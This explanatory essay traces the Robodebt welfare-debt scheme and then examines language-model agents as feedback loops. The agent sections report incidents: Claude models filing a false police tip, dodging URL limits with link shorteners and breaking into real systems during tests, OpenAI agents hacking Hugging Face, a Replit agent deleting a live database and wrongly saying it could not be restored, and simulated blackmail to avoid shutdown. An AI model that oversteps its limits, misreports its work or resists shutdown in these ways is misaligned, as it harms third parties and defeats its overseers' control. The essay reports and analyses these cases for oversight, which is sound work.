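Robodebt was an automated scheme that wrongly told hundreds of thousands of current and former Australian welfare recipients that they owed the government money. It ran from 2015 to November 2019, so officials had more than four years to catch its mistake, whereas an air-defence crew may have less than a minute to catch a machine's error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

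### From annual income to a fortnightly debt

Australia calculates many benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a fortnight receive less benefit for that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each person, but they didn't have to say when in the tax year they had paid it.

The department had for years compared the income recipients reported with tax figures. When the two disagreed, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details of each payment. Officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Under Robodebt, a computer sent the recipient a letter asking for an explanation online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't disprove the tax figure or agreed with it, the computer divided the income evenly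 over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It compared this average with what the person had reported, treated any apparent overpayment as a debt, and could add a 10% penalty. The department then took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, $26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $500. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. Her employer has given the tax office only the annual total, so the computer divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight. On that assumption her benefit should have been:

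500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $100

The computer therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total. The penalty raises this to $5,720, although she owes nothing.

She could have received the same debt even if she had logged on and truthfully confirmed that she earned $26,000 that year, because the computer would still have averaged the figure. Nobody warned recipients about this. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. A student who graduates in November and starts work in January earns no wages for part of the tax year and a full salary for the rest.

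Many people never answered the department, which wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Those who did respond might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging.

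Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the unlawful debts totalled at least A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of that from about 381,000 people. Beach also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

### The legal warnings

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Government lawyers saw before the scheme began that averaging income conflicted with this rule.

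| Date | Who gave the advice | Advice | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy | Averaging might not be consistent with the law | Left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet but kept it in the scheme |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | The law did not permit averaging tax data to work out a benefit | Left the advice in draft and did not act on it |
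| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor's office | Averaging could not prove the debt in a case then before the Federal Court | Recalculated that debt as zero and sought another opinion |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings | Stopped raising debts on averaging alone two months later |

In February 2015, Human Services told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the Department of Social Services believed the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet the next month stated that no new legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed.

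The best opportunity to stop Robodebt came in early 2017. The department had tested the online system on about 1,000 people before expanding to 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas 2016 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry.

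Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion, which cited no legislation or court decision, that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and said Human Services had since changed the plan by letting recipients correct the tax data, although that had been part of the plan from the start. The Ombudsman's inquiry could have ended the scheme, but in April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and the scheme resumed. Ministers and officials then cited his report against their critics for two years, which helped to protect the scheme.

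The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

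### Hundreds of tribunal decisions

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviewed government decisions. Shorten, the minister for government services, told parliament that the Royal Commission had counted 424 tribunal decisions against income averaging (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the law. The tribunal members who rejected averaging reasoned that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it can't prove a debt.

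Each decision bound Human Services only in the case before the tribunal. The department did what the tribunal ordered for that person, usually by finding other evidence of income, and kept averaging income for everyone else. In control-loop terms, the tribunal correctly measured the error hundreds of times, but nobody used those measurements to correct the averaging rule that caused it.

The department never appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, although its own litigation principles called for it to consider doing so when an important point of law needed settling. An appeal risked a ruling that applied to the whole scheme, while first-level decisions were unpublished, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily find them. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read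 key robodebt ruling* (2023). Crikey notes that the government had also defunded the council that oversaw the tribunal, in the same budget that launched Robodebt.

Appeals were also rare, because appealing took confidence and some idea of how the department had calculated the debt, which the notices didn't explain. The 424 decisions amount to about one for every thousand people with a Robodebt. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or testing them in court.

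### The end of the scheme and the cost of repair

Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. In the second, Amato, the government, which had the Solicitor-General's opinion, settled and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Some former ministers maintain that the government stopped the scheme when it learned of the problems, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet calls such claims "demonstrably false".

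Other recipients started a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the case. The government then promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It had expected the wider budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

A settlement in 2021 added about $112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, including evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. Two recipients sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Attorney-General Rowland described this in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* as potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history.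 Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. SBS puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements with their costs.

Most people whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without giving further evidence. Those with larger losses can apply for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onwards for individual ones. Only the roughly 125,000 people who registered by May 2026 can be paid. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, a problem the original letters also had.

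The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It wanted every budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law, and it wanted public servants to have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear route to review, and a body to audit the systems. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework in November 2024.

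These reforms make it harder to hide a legal problem from Cabinet or a tribunal decision from the public, but they do less to stop officials who know of a problem from carrying on anyway. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

### Was the machine to blame?

Robodebt was at least partly a failure of government, and some of its faults did not depend on automation. The averaging rule worked as its designers intended, and a clerk applying it by hand would have reached the same $5,720. Officials chose the rule against legal advice and defended it with false statements. In 2015, before the online system opened, staff ran a manual version that used the same tax data when recipients didn't respond.

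But clerks couldn't have done so nearly as fast. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years at 20,000 a year. Automation made the plan look affordable by removing the officer who contacted the recipient and the employer, who was also the person most likely to notice that a debt was wrong. The department later had to hire large numbers of temporary staff anyway, partly because the website worked badly.

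Michigan's experience allows a rough comparison between fully automated decisions and those involving staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. One of its methods spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who lost a job halfway through could appear to have hidden wages while unemployed. The agency treated a failure to respond as grounds for a fraud finding and charged penalties of up to four times the money at issue. It later reversed 93% of the 22,427 fully automated findings in an early review, and 85% of the 40,195 in a fuller one. Where staff had played some part, it reversed 44% of 22,589 findings. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a reversal means only that the agency hadn't shown fraud; the claimant may still have been paid the wrong amount. Human involvement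 seems to have prevented many errors, but the error rate was still unacceptably high.

The reply is therefore largely right about where Robodebt's fault began, though automation greatly multiplied the harm. The case still belongs in the record of containment, because people and institutions are responsible for containing failures. The rule was simple enough to explain in a sentence, officials had already paused the system once, and no aircraft or power station depended on it. It still ran for almost three years after newspapers reported its faults, because the people who could stop it did not. Another warning would probably have changed little, since they had budget savings to protect and, after 2017, their own assurances to the Ombudsman. They finally acted because someone outside the government sued and could put the question to a court.

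## Language-model agents

Robodebt applied one averaging rule, which officials had chosen beforehand, to every case. A language-model agent receives a request in ordinary words and, with no such rule for its task, works out each step after seeing the result of the last one.

### How the loop runs

A language-model agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text, predicts the next word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can only produce text on its own, but it becomes an agent when programmers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs computer commands.

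Suppose someone asks an agent to book a restaurant table for four on Friday evening. The model receives this request together with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. It predicts text, part of which is a command in a fixed format, for example to open the restaurant's booking page. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, opens the page, adds its contents to the text, and runs the model again on the full text. If no table is free at seven, the next prediction may be a command to try eight. The loop ends when the model writes a reply that contains no command, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost.

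The model usually stays the same throughout the task, while the growing text serves as the agent's memory of what it has already tried.

As in a cistern, the feedback loop runs through the outside world. The agent's command changes the booking page, and the new contents come back as input. This makes long tasks possible because the agent can correct its mistakes. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time but could never correct a mistake would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it caught and repaired nine in ten mistakes, it would finish about 90% of the time.

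### A sentence as the set point

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | A temperature | A request in words |
| Sensor | A metal strip | Tool results, which the software adds to the text |
| Error signal | Degrees above or below the set point | None that anyone can read off; the model judges what remains to be done |
| Actuator | The boiler switch | Software that carries out the model's commands |
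| Action range | Heat on or off | Whatever the tools and passwords allow |

A language-model agent works in a loop like a feedback controller's, but its goal is less like a set point. A thermostat can subtract the room's temperature from 20°C, but an agent asked to book "a table for four" can't calculate its distance from the goal that way. The model instead judges how close it is to finishing in the same run of predictions that produces its next command, so one misreading can make both wrong. The request also leaves out most of what the person wants. For example, it doesn't say that the agent mustn't cancel another customer's booking to free a table. Training shapes how the model fills such gaps, and researchers disagree about whether it uses an internal model of the world to do so.

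An agent also differs from a thermostat in that its instructions and measurements arrive in the same form, as text. The temperature of a room can't change a thermostat's set point, but a web page can contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes this as a recurring weakness of models that have tools and read text they did not write.

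An agent's range of actions is also much harder to state than a heater's. An agent that can run commands on an internet-connected computer can attempt almost anything a person could at the same keyboard. The operator decides how much of this a person approves. Some agents ask before each command, and others continue unless somebody stops them. Patriot crews had the same choice between semi-automatic and automatic modes. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has run its tools without asking by default since mid-August 2026.

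Finally, the same model serves many tasks. MCAS did one job on one type of aircraft, whereas a language model may probe a company's network in one loop and book restaurant tables in another. The developer can therefore correct a fault everywhere by changing one model, but a fault can also appear in tasks that nobody tested.

### What agents can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time. For the best agents of early 2025, that length was about an hour. A year later it was more than a working day, and newer models can handle still longer tasks. An agent that fails half the time is far from dependable, and METR's tasks have clear tests of success, which much office work lacks. But the measure does show that agents can now carry out long sequences of steps without help.

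Outsiders can see this ability most clearly in computer security. In one common test, capture the flag, the agent must navigate a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Another, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. During 2026, agents taking tests of this kind repeatedly broke into the computers of real organisations. This is better evidence of their skill than a high score, although the tests were not designed to produce it.

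### The October 2026 report

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a list of things that its Claude models had done on real websites without anybody intending them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

- Claude used basic flaws in software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
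- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States.

The shortened links are a minor but clear example of how an agent gets past a limit. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the limit was on the length of a web address. A shortening service replaces a long address with a short one that leads to the same page. The short address met the limit, which did not restrict where an address led.

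Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This figure is a share of the failures, so it doesn't measure how often Claude does this across all its work. In many of the cases, the task was ambiguous or impossible.

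A heating controller with integral action also persists when the set point is out of reach, but it can do nothing more once the heater is at full power. A language-model agent has many other options, and if the permitted route fails, it may try a different kind of command, possibly one that no person would have approved. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely. Unlike a heater, an agent can also report that the task can't be done.

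In the case that drew the most attention, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Although it had not met a blocked route, Claude filled in the tip form for one of the murders. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

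The form was open to the public, so Claude did not have to break into anything, and an access control that blocks intruders would not have stopped the tip. Claude followed its instruction fairly literally, which on this page meant giving false information to homicide detectives.

Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam. It did little harm because the website had never forwarded it to the police, not because of Anthropic's own monitoring.

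Anthropic judged that all the cases in the report had "minimal real-world impact". The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it notified every agency involved, so those agencies could contradict it.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than those it disclosed over the summer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four security tests, one of them from January 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions.

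The prompt in these tests described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left the connection open. When Claude's search led to real systems, Claude treated them as part of the exercise. It used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. In the July statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic explains that one company became a target because its name happened to match a fictional name in the test.

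TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen systems downloaded the package, according to Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model carried on after suspecting that its target was real, while another stopped.

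The false information in the prompt was certainly a large part of the cause, but not all of it. When Anthropic later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic therefore calls the behaviour misaligned. It also points out that the models worked only on the exercise they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done.

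The real break-ins were milder in one respect than the best-known laboratory result, because the agents went too far in pursuit of an assigned task. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to prevent its own shutdown.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, when it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The rate also comes from a hacking exercise with the safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often the public versions would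 do the same.

In the most extensive break-in, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The activity that led to it began in May 2026. The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI says they were trying to complete security tests, including ExploitGym.

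The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test run, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. The earlier agents had expanded what a later one could do, without any need for the runs to communicate. Testing each agent alone would miss this kind of interaction.

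OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but Hugging Face says in a statement listed by the AI Incident Database that it detected the intrusion itself. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. By then, its agents had hacked US government websites and flooded a United Nations site with requests. TNW reports that a model from Meta also hacked a real company during a safety test, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's training.

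### Agents in users' hands

Developers run their riskiest tests with safeguards turned off, and they search their own records afterwards. Failures in ordinary use become known mainly through user reports, which makes them harder to count.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though he had told it in writing to make no more changes. It then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he tried the restore function himself and it worked. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from the ones that hold live data.

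Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, asked a personal assistant agent to make a gym booking, and it exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system. To test whether this was a fluke, researchers at Aikido, a security company, built an imitation booking site with two weaknesses like those in Bird's account and connected it to the same kind of assistant, running Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent exploited the site in nine out of ten conversations. The conversations averaged 113 messages and tool calls each, so a person approving every step would have had a lot to review.

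Aikido's result covers only what happens when a flaw is within reach, so it can't show how often agents encounter one. It does suggest that a polite request to a model is a weak safeguard. Replit's remedy was stronger because it changed what the agent could reach, regardless of what the agent understood. TechRepublic similarly recommends that companies put controls both in an agent's instructions and in the systems that receive its commands and check its identity.

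### Access limits, pauses and outside reviewers

The quickest way to stop such failures is to limit the range of actions an agent can take. Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest security tests from the internet, and in October it disconnected all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop this behaviour. The UK institute no longer provides internet access by default in its security tests. Neither step directly helps customers, because a booking agent, for example, needs the internet to make bookings. Anthropic also acknowledges that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use, which are what customers want agents for.

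Developers have also paused training, which delays new models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It paused the training of one of its most capable models again in September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped work in some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run. Anthropic had argued that there would be no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

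A developer can also withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government believed users could get past their safeguards. Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was but suspended both models for everybody, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Withdrawing a model resembles the grounding of the 737 MAX but is quicker, because the models run on computers that the company controls or can cut off. Withdrawal wouldn't work for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

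Most of these measures depend on someone finding the failure, and that has been slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, from January, which came to light in August only because staff were collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as severe or worse. That is reassuring about the past, although a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may miss some of the same problems they do. Capable agents are also becoming harder to monitor.

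METR has signed an agreement to investigate the incidents, and two independent organisations have published analyses of what went wrong at OpenAI. The January case suggests that outside review can be useful even before the reviewer reads anything, because the company has to assemble its records. Outside testing also carries risks. The UK institute's test of a dangerous ability affected people who had nothing to do with the test.

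State law probably doesn't require developers to disclose most of these incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report within 72 hours. But California defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. A false tip with a spam label falls well outside that definition, and most of the break-ins probably do too, because they hurt nobody physically. The public knows about them largely because Hugging Face, the UK institute and the developers chose to publish. After the October report, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

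## Whether a learned goal differs in kind from a set point

A homeowner who finds the house too hot can read the set point on the thermostat's dial and turn it down. Nobody can read or adjust the persistence that led Claude models to work around restrictions this way, so Anthropic has to change the training, retrain the models and test whether the behaviour has changed.

A common objection to the continuum argument rests on the contrast between a set point and a learned goal. A set point is a number that somebody chose and stored in a known place, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind language models, adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights until the network's outputs score well. None of those numbers is the goal. If the trained network has a goal, it is one the adjustments happened to produce, and people have to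 infer it from the network's behaviour or internal patterns.

The objection makes one claim about where a goal comes from and another about whether anyone can read and change it. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first, while the experiments mostly concern the second.

### Dretske on wiring and learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning changes the explanation of what an animal or machine does. He distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater at 68°F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause because it sets off the process at that moment. The structuring cause is the work of the person who connected the thermostat to the heater, which explains why a cold room starts the heater and not the washing machine.

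The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about temperature, but it controls the heater only because a designer knew this and connected the two.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the contrasting example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and the bird comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state came to control pecking partly because it correlates with the pellets. If it had occurred at random, pecking in response would have brought no particular reward. On Dretske's account, the state now has the function of indicating red pellets and amounts to a belief about them.

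Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why learning should have this special status, since evolution or a designer can set up the same relationship. The simplest answer is that without a learning requirement, agents would include thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, though he accepts Dretske's requirement. It would hardly have persuaded Dennett, who already counted the thermostat as a minimal believer.

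Ludwig raises a problem of timing. The bird's state becomes a belief only once it controls pecking, so the belief can't explain how the state took control. The earlier correlation with red pellets explains that. He also imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago. Other people would still explain that person's actions by reasons, even though no history of learning lies behind those actions.

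These objections damage Dretske's theory of belief, but a practical difference remains. The thermostat's designer had to know what the strip indicates in order to use it, while nobody, including the person who supplies the pellets, has to know what the bird's visual state indicates. If every red pellet was also round, the state might track roundness rather than redness, and the bird would behave the same way until somebody offered it a red cube.

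### Learning from consequences

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, which compares each answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights. Through this training, patterns of activity that accompany pictures of pandas came to produce the answer "panda", which satisfies Dretske's conditions. Yet AlexNet doesn't pursue anything, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next.

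In reinforcement learning, a program's output affects its next input, and the feedback is a score instead of a correct answer. Butlin gives the example of a program that learned to play Atari video games using a form of Q-learning, the method also used by the simulated pricing programs that learned to collude. Q-learning passes credit for a score back to the steps that led to it. Suppose that picking up a key earns nothing, opening a door with it earns 10 points, and the program values a point one step later at 90% of a point now. Once the program has learned the door's value, its estimate for the key rises from 0 towards 9. It will then fetch the key instead of a coin worth 2, because the key opens the door.

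Butlin counts a system as an agent only if learning that is sensitive to the consequences of its outputs has shaped those outputs. On this view, a network that learned to copy the Atari player's every move by supervised learning would not be an agent, even though it would play identically. The original player remains an agent even after engineers stop its training. Language models that have only learned to predict text are not agents, because their predictions during training never affect what they read next. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with many steps, so current language-model agents probably meet the condition. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) also argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

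The Atari player and its copy are equally dangerous. A system can be an agent in Butlin's sense even if its designers wrote in its goal, as the profit-seeking pricing programs show. Reinforcement learning explains how a system comes to choose means to an end, but experiments are needed to find out whether the system can also acquire an end that its designers did not choose.

### A thermostat connected to an air conditioner

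*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it goes right, its chance of reaching the cheese is:

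0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, and going right only 30%. A mouse that learns about the change will start going left, so it is an agent.

A thermostat fails this test. Suppose an electrician mistakenly wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the strip closes the switch, the air conditioner cools the room further, and the switch stays closed. Kenton and colleagues consider a similar case, a heater altered so that it cools, and conclude that the existing thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't adapt. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

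Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so the finished system generally won't adapt and is not an agent. The training process is one. This reverses Butlin's verdict on the Atari player:

| System | Dretske's conditions, as Butlin reads them | Butlin's condition | Kenton and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
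| Thermostat | Fails, because a designer made the connection | Fails | Fails alone, passes together with its designers |
| Atari player after training | Passes | Passes | Fails alone, passes together with its training |
| Supervised copy of the Atari player | Passes | Fails | Fails alone |

A language-model agent controlling the same air conditioner would probably pass, even though its weights are just as fixed. It would receive temperature readings that kept falling and could try the opposite command, or somebody could tell it about the wires. Control engineers have also designed controllers that work out whether more output raises or lowers the reading, and these would pass too. The test therefore separates systems that adapt from systems that don't, and both the older and the newer machines include some of each.

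Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such disagreements have no answer until an observer decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The choice of boundary determines, for example, whether the thermostat includes its designers. The choice of goals matters because even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. They also quote the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh, who observed in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

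Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but a person's purpose usually narrows them. A tenant in the freezing room has to deal with the thermostat as it is, because its designers are not there to rewire it. An insurer deciding whether to cover next year's model has good reason to include the designers within the system's boundary, because they can correct the next version. The argument weakens any claim that AI differs in kind because it alone has agency, since whether something has agency depends on where one draws the boundary. It doesn't affect the claim that nobody can read a learned goal off a dial.

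### Coins and keys

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that training can produce a goal that nobody wrote into the program. They trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps its way to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this kind of failure, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal, goal misgeneralisation.

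The reward in this experiment was correct, since the program scored only for reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every training level, so the score did not favor either goal. In another of the team's games, programs trained where keys were scarce and chests plentiful kept collecting keys even when they had more than enough for the chests. In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described a program that had learned to follow an expert guide through a course. It also followed a bad guide, although this lost it points.

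These were small programs in simple games. In CoinRun, researchers can easily fix the confusion by putting the coin in different places during training. But they have to suspect it first, and a real task may contain many such coincidences.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a milder version in a language model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in about 67% of runs.

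The key did little to hurt the agent's performance. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with no door. On the two-route grids, it succeeded in 71.4% of runs with a key and 75.5% of runs without one, a gap too small to mean much with about 100 pairs of runs. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were for, which may have drawn attention to the key, but nobody had asked the agent to collect keys or rewarded it for doing so in this task.

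### How closely models keep to a request

A language-model agent gets its immediate goal from a request, which anyone can read and rewrite. If the request worked like a set point, the hidden results of training would matter less. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities towards the goal in a prompt. They first measured how well each model did the separate parts of a task, then calculated how well it could do the whole:

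goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give a 15 cm tower, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. If it builds a 16.4 cm tower, it scores 0.7.

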